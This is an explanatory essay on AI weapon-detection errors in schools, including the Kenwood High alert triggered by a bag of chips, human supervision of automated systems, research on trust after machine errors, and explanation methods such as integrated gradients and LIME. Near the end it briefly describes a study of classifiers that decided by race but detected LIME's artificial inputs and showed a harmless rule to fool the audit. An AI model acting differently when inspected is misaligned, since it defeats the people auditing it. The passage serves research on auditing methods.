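The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 percent of them required a call to the police. That is consistent with the illustrative figure of 0.03 percent, but also with one thirty times higher. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer suing the district says it gets 12 false positives a day. If so, each camera averages one about every 790 days, which is close to the rate assumed above.

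The inspector general's finding doesn't show that 99 percent of alerts were false positives, although The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents it that way. An alert about a police officer's own pistol would be correct but wouldn't require a call to the police, and a false alert about a realistic toy might require one.

Human reviewers remove most false alerts, but they have to be very accurate. If a reviewer wrongly passes 1 percent of the 3,470, the police still get about 35 false reports a year for each real gun. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut this to about one false report every three years, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, which is unlikely if both look at the same blurry picture.

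### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are threats that produce no alert. The figures in this table are again illustrative and assume 9,500 cameras and one visible gun a year.

| Score needed for an alert | False alerts a year | Visible guns missed | False alerts per gun detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34,700 | 2% | 35,400 |
| 0.80 | 3,470 | 10% | 3,850 |
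| 0.95 | 347 | 40% | 580 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the chance that a picture shows a gun, M the harm done by missing a gun, and F the harm done by a false alert. Sending the alert does less harm on average if

p > F / (F + M)

If a district considers a missed gun 10,000 times as bad as a false alert, it should send an alert for any picture with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a gun. Thousands of false alerts per gun can therefore be sensible, but only if each false alert does little harm. The harm is small when a false alert takes a minute of a reviewer's time, and much larger when some false alerts bring armed police.

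False alarms can also distract school staff from other security work. Evolv sells scanners that students walk through at the entrance. In a Motherboard report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a principal called the scanners' first day "probably the least safe day" because staff had to search almost every child and could not watch the halls. Some administrators also said the scanners missed common handguns at commonly used settings. Administrators told Education Week (2023) that making the machines less sensitive would reduce false alarms but might let guns through.

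Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, tried Evolv's scanners at six high schools in 2023. The scanners gave more than 17,500 alerts in roughly 73,000 scans, or about 24 percent, and staff recovered 10 weapons, one for every 1,750 alerts, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council to hold hearing on AI weapon detection in schools*. If the scanners missed nothing, about one scan in 7,300 involved a weapon, so a scan that set off an alert was only about four times as likely as the average scan to involve one. Searching a quarter of the students at random would have found two or three of the ten weapons on average.

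Many of the false alarms came from Chromebook laptops, so the schools had students take them out of their bags before walking through, according to WMAR-2 News' *Weapons detection system eyed by Baltimore City Schools accused of over-promising*. The same report describes a 2021 field test in which the scanners missed 42 percent of knives. Evolv says it has improved the system since then, and the organisation that ran the test says the results don't translate directly to schools because it had set up the scanners for a professional sporting event. In 2022, though, a student in Utica, New York, brought a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners and later stabbed a classmate, and the district went back to metal detectors.

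According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's "weapons detection" scanners differed from metal detectors only in their marketing, because they detect only metal and can be set off by harmless metal objects. A settlement in November 2024 required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and to let schools cancel their contracts.

### The Kenwood High School alert

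On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with three friends, waiting for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Shortly before 7:04 pm, Omnilert's software flagged something he was holding. Its confidence was 90 percent, according to a legal complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the picture and passed it on.

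At 7:04 the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police. Three officials, including a police sergeant, reviewed it and cancelled it by 7:06, and the system sent everyone a cancellation notice. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows no further action until 7:17, when the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned there. The resource officer called the local precinct because it was after hours. The complaint says the police sent officers at 7:21. The first arrived at 7:23.

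At least six police cars came, and many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made Allen and his friends kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun.

Far fewer than nine in ten alerts with the software's 90 percent score may show a gun. Suppose the score was right for a training collection in which half the pictures contained guns. A picture with that score would then be nine times as likely to show a gun as not. But if only one in 1,000 suspicious objects on a real camera is a gun, a picture with the same score has about a 0.9 percent chance of showing one.

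People still disagree about what set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand as it held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, not to the bag. The two explanations may overlap, since a network's score can depend on the hand and the object together. An engineer could test them by running the software on copies of the picture with the bag recoloured or the hand moved.

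It is also unclear whether a person would have made the same mistake. Omnilert's team thought the picture looked like a gun, and the spokesman said it would still look like one to most people. The officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps, according to the complaint. Police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked nothing like a gun. Omnilert has declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge.

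People made the later mistakes, though the alert system's design made them easier to make. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that someone who enlarged the picture on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The district first said the principal had followed protocol, then said administrators are supposed to deal directly with its central security office. Investigators could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because the district had no attendance records.

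The district sent the alert to all 15 people before its staff had checked it, supposedly just to make them aware of it. Any of them could then call the police, and a cancellation worked only if all of them saw it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, showing the alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and training staff and police twice a year.

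The police could have made a final check. Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* reports that, according to a lawyer for the students, all the officers had the photograph, and people let AI replace their judgement. The lawsuit alleges that the officers did not review the photograph before drawing their guns. If they had looked at it and still trusted the alert, this would be a clear case of automation bias. They were also responding to a school's report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which would probably have alarmed them even without the software.

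Allen and his friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, reasoning that it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That is weak evidence, because a network that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. A better test would compare false alert rates for people of different races over the same amount of footage. Davis still believes that bias played a part, and he also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a finding about the software can't settle.

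On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and several officials. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools using such systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by some of the students' lawyers. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome.

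### A missed gun and a clarinet

Omnilert's software had missed a real gun nine months earlier. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another before he killed himself. The system was running but sent no alert. Omnilert told Undark that no camera running its software had a view of the gun.

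If that is right, the software never had a picture of the gun, and no detection threshold would have caught it. A guard watching the same pictures would also have missed the gun, so this was not an error that only a machine would make. Omnilert has since recommended that schools run the software on every suitable camera. More coverage would help only if an attacker showed the gun well before firing. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived two minutes after the police sent help, which is far longer than the Antioch shooting lasted.

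A survivor has sued Omnilert, citing marketing claims that its software could detect a weapon before anyone fired a shot, according to Futurism. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* says his claim that the company failed to warn schools about known limits, such as camera placement and lighting, may be more important. That claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed.

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the human review failed as well. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* reports that ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and that the alert got past the company's reviewers. The school went into lockdown and police responded. The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so,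 the same pose may have fooled both the software and the reviewers, and showing the reviewers a longer stretch of video would have helped more than adding reviewers.

### Evidence of benefit

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert and the district's superintendent both said the software had done what it was supposed to do, which was to flag a possible threat for people to check. A detector set to avoid misses will produce false alarms, so this is a fair defence of the software. But it does little to defend the whole arrangement, in which a cancelled alert still led to an armed response.

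Cost is part of the appeal. Baltimore County pays Omnilert $2.6 million over three years to monitor 9,500 cameras, or about $91 per camera per year, and no district could hire people to watch that many cameras for that price. Districts also say the technology deters students from bringing weapons to school. Ronald Applin, head of security for Atlanta's schools, told Education Week that schools have to understand its limits and work around them.

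Entrance scanners do find weapons. In January 2025 police arrested a student after an Evolv system led staff to a loaded gun in his backpack. Gwinnett County, Georgia, which has put Evolv's scanners in every middle and high school, reported five guns and 97 knives on its campuses in one school year and two handguns and 57 knives in part of the next, according to WSB-TV's *Gwinnett County completes weapons detector rollout in middle and high schools* (2026). The drop could reflect deterrence, but the second count covers a shorter period. Both handguns in that count belonged to parents who had brought them by accident, and the totals do not show how many of the weapons an ordinary metal detector would have found.

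There is much less evidence for cameras. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but this figure includes fake ones. The Florida district that pays $250,000 for its software would not say whether the software had ever stopped a real threat. Undark found little or no evidence that AI detection has prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied the technology, told the magazine that the algorithms work well scientifically but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

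School shootings are so rare that it would be hard to measure whether detection software prevents them. Omnilert's software is in more than 600 schools. If each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a shooting in a given year, an illustrative figure, there would be about one shooting every three years across all of them, and it would take decades to tell whether the software had halved the rate. False alarms and misses would be much easier to count, but no federal agency even tracks which schools use AI detectors, according to Education Week (2026). Maryland has begun a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in its schools, described in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025).

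### Armed sentries and early warning

Some sentry systems carry weapons. In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun with cameras and software for detecting people, meant for the border with North Korea. It could ask an approaching person for a password and recognise raised arms as surrender. South Korea tested it in the demilitarised zone in 2010, and a company spokesman argued at the time that, unlike human guards, the machine does not lose concentration or fall asleep.

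The sentry gun has an easier detection task than a school camera, because almost nobody is allowed in the zone and it only has to detect people, while the camera has to tell a firearm from a bag of crisps. But a person crossing the border may not be an attacker. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got past the fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of the South Korean guards' barracks to defect. A machine might well have detected him sooner, but shooting him would have been a terrible mistake.

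Samsung Techwin said in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically and that a human operator had to decide, but earlier accounts had described an automatic mode. If that mode existed, a commander could have let the gun fire without an operator's decision. An operator who sees only the machine's pictures may also accept its assessment, as most people did when a robot's assessment differed from theirs in the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues.

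The best-known case of a person rejecting a military alarm is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the launches.

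Petrov could weigh the alert against other information. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the system because it was so new. Radar operators also saw no missiles, though this was weak evidence at first because ground radar could not detect missiles below the horizon. The reviewers at Kenwood and in Florida, by contrast, had to judge mainly from pictures supplied by the system they were checking.

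Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He thought his civilian education had helped, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. Petrov's superiors would then have had only minutes to decide whether to launch, and might have decided against it.

A human check failed during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and its operators accepted the classification and fired. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

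## How people respond to errors they would not make themselves

Schneier and Sanders give examples of the safeguards that people have built against their own mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. These safeguards work because human mistakes are fairly predictable and tend to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may well admit to not knowing the subject.

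Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes come without the usual warning signs. A language model might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to make a calculus mistake, and with equal confidence. Someone who checked only the difficult parts of its work would miss the error about cabbages. As remedies, they suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes and building new kinds of checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a human expert would not put up with, and combining the answers.

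Some machine errors cluster around conditions that few people would think of as difficult. The models that traced spirals failed far more often on tightly wound ones, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. Engineers can predict such errors once they have found the condition, but users cannot predict them from an ordinary sense of what is hard.

Some remedies also work less well when errors cluster. A casino can replace a tired dealer with a fresh one, but replacing one Waymo with another changes nothing, because both run the same software. Asking a model the same question again also doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time, though rewording the question may help more.

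Machines sometimes signal uncertainty. A Waymo in Austin, for example, sent a question to a remote assistant about a stopped school bus. But even when a machine signals uncertainty appropriately, the wrong action can still follow.

### Judging a machine as one would judge a person

Suppose a teacher has a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong pupils get 99 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones right, and weak pupils get 80 and 10 percent. The table shows what the teacher should conclude from a single answer.

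| The pupil's answer | How often a strong pupil does this | How often a weak pupil does this | Chance that this pupil is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Right on an easy problem | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Wrong on a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Wrong on an easy problem | 1% | 20% | 5% |

People are impressed when a pupil solves a hard problem and think much less of a pupil who fails an easy one. This is sound reasoning, because problems that are easy for most people are easy for nearly every pupil. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason the same way about a machine, even though problems that are easy for most people may be hard for it. They call this habit human projection.

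Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5, in the version available in August 2023, 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, and the average person 67 percent. But ChatGPT got roughly a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, including questions that almost everyone could answer.

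The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately. On average, they expected it to answer about 90 percent of the easiest questions and 65 percent of the hardest correctly, which was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. A single example also affected their predictions as the teacher's reasoning would suggest. The estimates imply that seeing ChatGPT solve a very hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve a very easy one, and that seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

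This habit can persist even after much experience. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78 percent of the time on easy problems and 23 percent on hard ones. Giving the AI only the hard problems yields the best overall success rate, 72 percent, but 34 percent of participants ended up giving it every problem, which yields 66 percent. They had apparently concluded that because the AI was better at hard problems, it must also be better at easy ones.

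That figure was for an AI with a name and a chatty, human style. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal "black box", only 15 percent of participants delegated everything to it, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55 to 73 percent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason to doubt that making a machine seem more human helps people use it well.

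ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and the errors of newer ones may more closely match what people find difficult. The evidence about how people generalise is less likely to be out of date. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. But they generalised between related subjects, for example from chemistry to metabolism, and they revised their estimates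 more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

These generalisations could fail badly. People who saw Llama-2, a model released by Meta, correctly work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it could not. Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore be worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. A user will soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, but may trust the second with all of mathematics and so get more wrong answers from it.

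Among eight real models tested in one study, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user would rely on a model that seemed more than 50 percent likely to be right, but worst when the user required 99 percent. The second result is weak, because the models' scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they came from a program trained to imitate the participants' judgements.

A passenger who watches a self-driving car merge smoothly into fast traffic could just as easily assume that it will avoid a utility pole, although the participants in these experiments were not judging cars.

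### What errors do to trust

People may lose more trust in a machine that fails at something easy than in one that fails at something hard. In 2006 the psychologist Poornima Madhavan and colleagues tested this with an automated aid that helped people look for targets. For some participants the aid missed only easy targets, and for others it missed only difficult ones. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. False alarms had much the same effect as misses.

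This reaction was clearly a mistake in the first of their experiments. An aid that errs only on easy targets is ideal for a person who can see those targets unaided and can follow the aid on all the others. Participants instead rejected its advice on the difficult targets, where it was most useful. Their suspicion would often be more reasonable outside the laboratory, since a user doesn't know in advance that an aid is perfect on the difficult cases.

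A more recent study suggests that people penalize an AI more for errors a human would easily avoid, but that this extra penalty is smaller than the penalty for making any error. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which people rated an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Missing a person lowered the AI's rating by about 30 points, even if that person was barely visible. Missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by only about 12 points more. Ratings were no higher when the AI found fifteen people than when it found one.

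Errors affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports this in 75 people who each did 40 memory trials with an automated adviser, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same in people supervising a simulated technical system. This response may be rational, because one more success from a machine that is usually right gives its user little new information.

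Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits less neatly in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after the first video, each participant bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were in the choice. The researchers combined these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

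| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle and pushed it along | −3.40 |
| Moved to the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

Almost anyone can put a bottle in a bin, so all five of the robot's errors are ones people would not normally make. The contrast between easy and hard tasks therefore can't explain why some errors reduced trust more than others. Fumbling a bottle is the most human of the five, and throwing away a stapler instead of a bottle is among the strangest. If strangeness destroyed trust, the stapler error should have reduced trust in the robot more than the fumble did.

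Participants seem to have asked themselves whether the robot could do the task. A robot that smoothly drops a stapler in the bin has shown that it can pick things up and put them there. One participant believed in its abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item". A robot that cannot close its gripper on a bottle has not shown that it can pick things up at all. This would also be consistent with the reaction of the parents described below, who lost faith in a chatbot that answered the wrong question, since understanding the question is most of what a chatbot has to do.

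Simpler explanations are possible. Of the people who saw the flask go into the bin, 42 percent thought the robot had succeeded, so many of them were not reacting to an error. The evidence for any difference among the five failures also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran. After two successful videos, 95 percent of all participants were again betting on the robot with at least moderate confidence.

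If this pattern is real, people lose more confidence in a machine that freezes than in one that confidently does the wrong thing. That is worrying for safety because freezing usually does less harm. For example, a driverless car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus looks more competent than one that stops before a puddle, unless the observer has noticed the children.

In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 905 people who had or were expecting children read real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood a question. The researchers chose pairs of answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but in each pair one mistake was more understandable than the other. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat would be a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75 percent more after the less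 understandable mistakes. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to some articles, 39 percent of those who had seen the less understandable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful, and the less understandable mistakes were poor evidence that they weren't.

### Explanations, apologies and denials

A company whose machine has failed in public usually wants people to trust it again. Several experiments show that trust can easily recover without good reason.

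Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made errors seem less alarming, but it increased trust and reliance whether or not the aid was reliable, so it did not help people tell a good aid from a bad one.

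*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could send a robot to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or steer it themselves. After each failed delivery, the robot gave a short or long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake." The researchers fitted a model in which each person's trust is either high or low. Participants with high trust kept it after 88 percent of denials, 83 percent of short explanations, 74 percent of long ones and 67 percent of apologies. Once trust was low, a long explanation restored it 10 percent of the time and a denial never did.

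The analysis included only 16 people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the scoring rules are informative. The robot succeeded on 75 percent of deliveries, whatever it had told people. A success earned 50 points and a failure lost 100, so sending the robot gained 12.5 points on average, while steering it by hand always earned 30. Participants who kept their trust were therefore more likely to make the worse choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials, but a sincere explanation that persuaded people to keep sending the robot would have lost them just as many points.

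A robot's apology seems to affect how much people like it more than how competent they think it is. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had a four-legged robot bring foam bricks to 30 students. Average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. It recovered to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The robot's friendliness ratings recovered fully, but its competence ratings recovered only in part, which is sensible because an apology is no evidence that the next delivery will go better. Every participant got the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

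People are less forgiving when a machine has done harm on purpose. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated military mission in which a partner led the participant into danger, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired every aspect of trust, while the second restored belief in the partner's ability but not in its goodwill or principles. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no difference. Many of the driving faults are hard to classify as either errors or choices. Waymo's cars detected the school buses and drove on because the software prioritized another aim, which a parent might well regard as a choice.

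### Why a supervisor can miss an obvious error

Supervisors of automated systems rarely look directly at the scene, so they may miss non-human errors that someone looking at it should catch easily.

Supervisors often have little time, as was the case for the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet. They may also see the situation only through a narrow question, like the one Waymo's remote assistant answered wrongly in Austin. An open question, such as "What is the bus doing?", might have drawn more attention to the children.

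Faults are also rare. A safety driver in a Waymo could have worked for decades without encountering a violation like the ones around school buses, and would have had to be watching when one happened. INTERS's *Making Automation Work* describes the resulting "automation paradox", in which operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, so accidents become less likely but can be worse when they happen.

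In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which tends to happen in unusual conditions that call for more skill than ordinary operation. But operators who spend their days watching a machine get little practice at running the plant. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, operators also can't check those decisions by repeating them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

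Her argument about lost skill applies only partly to non-human errors. Drivers don't need practice to recognise a utility pole, but a driver who has been reading for an hour needs time to look up and work out where the car is heading, and may be out of practice at steering round obstacles quickly.

Extra time alone does not ensure that people notice an error. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day to notice that their ship was off course. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose, and the navigation system had switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. A second, independent positioning instrument on the bridge was working, but the officers did not compare the two positions.

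Human projection can also mislead supervisors about which answers to check. ChatGPT 3.5 got 75 of the 414 maths questions wrong, and its errors were spread almost evenly across easy and hard questions. A supervisor with time to check only a fifth of the answers would naturally choose the hardest fifth. That would cover only about 15 of the errors, on questions most people would get wrong themselves. The easiest fifth contained about as many errors, and nearly anyone could have corrected them.

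Human supervision can reduce accuracy. In experiments on matching photographs of faces, people who made the final decision with advice from a simulated recognition system were less accurate on average than the system alone. They failed to correct some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers.

### When supervision works

Supervision is most likely to work when the system can wait safely for an answer. A car that has stopped for a school bus loses little by waiting another half-minute, but a car approaching a flood at 40 mph has to slow down before anyone replies.

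The supervisor also needs information independent of the machine's conclusion. Stanislav Petrov had his own idea of what an American attack would look like, whereas a reviewer who sees one cropped picture of a supposed gun has little else to judge by. Making people commit to their own answer first is not enough, since participants in the drone simulation did that and still deferred to a robot that was guessing. A second observer can catch only the errors it does not share with the first.

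People supervise a machine better when they know where it tends to fail. Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's limits. According to King's College London's summary of her later work on security screening, background information improved both trust and use, even for a relatively unproven system. Experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that such information should be precise. For example, a guard who is told that a detector misses half of all handguns at more than 20 metres after dark knows when to look for themselves, whereas a warning that it "may err in poor light" mostly excuses the errors.

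People need artificial practice at catching rare faults. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, then show screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners therefore see threats more often, stay in practice and get feedback. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, this kind of feedback led people to stop following an assistant that was consistently wrong. The operator of a gun detector could similarly add known misses and false alarms to a reviewer's queue, which would also show how many the reviewer catches.

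Finally, the supervisor's decision has to take effect, which the cancellation of the alert at Kenwood High School did not.

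## How the reasons behind a decision can be recovered

A machine's makers can sometimes find out in advance where it tends to fail by working out what its decisions depend on.

Suppose a school's detector gives a score of 0.90 for "gun" to a photograph of a student holding a folded crisp packet near his hip. The score might depend on the packet's outline, the shine of the foil, the position of his hand or even the car park behind him. Omnilert and Maryland's inspector general disagreed about much the same question after the false alarm at Kenwood High School.

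### Heat maps

Attribution methods give each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to the score, and usually display the numbers as a heat map. The simplest is a gradient map, which an engineer makes by extending the backward calculation used in training to the pixels. This gives ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score F changes as pixel xᵢ gets brighter.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, which is misleading when the score has reached its maximum. Suppose the score equals the amount x of gun-like outline in the picture until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. If x is 2 for the packet, a tiny change in x does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the outline is the whole reason for the score.

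In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The engineer chooses a baseline image x′, often a black one, fades gradually from it to the real photograph, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x rises from 0 to 2 during the fade. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the entire score. Attributions from this method always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

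The choice of baseline can hide the reason for a decision. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets no attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, a matt black pistol would get almost no attribution, even if the score depended heavily on it.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, doesn't need the network's weights. It divides the photograph into patches, greys out a random selection of them, and records the new score. After several hundred trials it fits a simple formula to the results:

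score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a grey one. Trials that changed the photograph less count more. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest values of w. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not. LIME correctly identified the snow as the reason the classifier labelled a husky as a wolf.

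The formula gives each patch a separate contribution. If the detector responds only to a hand and a packet together, LIME will split the credit between them without showing that the detector needs both. Half-grey photographs are also unlike anything a camera produces. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this kind of difference in 2020. Their classifiers decided by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked like one of LIME's artificial ones, and LIME mostly reported the harmless rule.

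### Checking the heat maps

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change completely.

Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative signals on the way back, looked almost the same. They resembled the output of a program that finds edges. Integrated gradients also kept some of the picture's outlines, because the formula multiplies by the picture. An engineer who saw a sharp outline of the packet on such a map might conclude that the detector relied on the packet's shape, even though any network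 would have produced much the same map.

In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that the test also has limits. Randomising the upper layers tends to leave strong signals from the lower layers dominant, so even a good map should change only partly, and meaningless noise can pass easily. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, though failing it is a serious warning.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem in 2024 that applies to methods that pass as well as those that fail. Suppose only the darkness of the held object varies. The baseline scores 0.1 and the photograph 0.9, so by completeness the attribution for darkness must be 0.8. It is 0.8 whether the score rises steadily with darkness or peaks at a slightly lighter shade and then falls to 0.9, so an engineer cannot tell from the attribution whether a slightly lighter packet would score lower.

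Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature, or at telling whether the model uses a spurious feature. This is a worst case, and networks trained on real photographs may behave more simply. The researchers advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Here, the engineer would lighten the packet and look at the score.

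### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A heat map for one photograph can look reasonable while the detector uses a shortcut on many others. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published a way to search a whole collection for such shortcuts. They made a heat map for every picture in a category, shrank the maps, and used a program to group similar ones, so a person only needed to look at a few examples from each group.

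Researchers mapped which parts of a picture influenced the decisions of an older kind of classifier that was good at recognising horses. In one group of pictures, the maps highlighted the bottom left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same source and had its copyright tag there. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier called it a horse. They named such cases after Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

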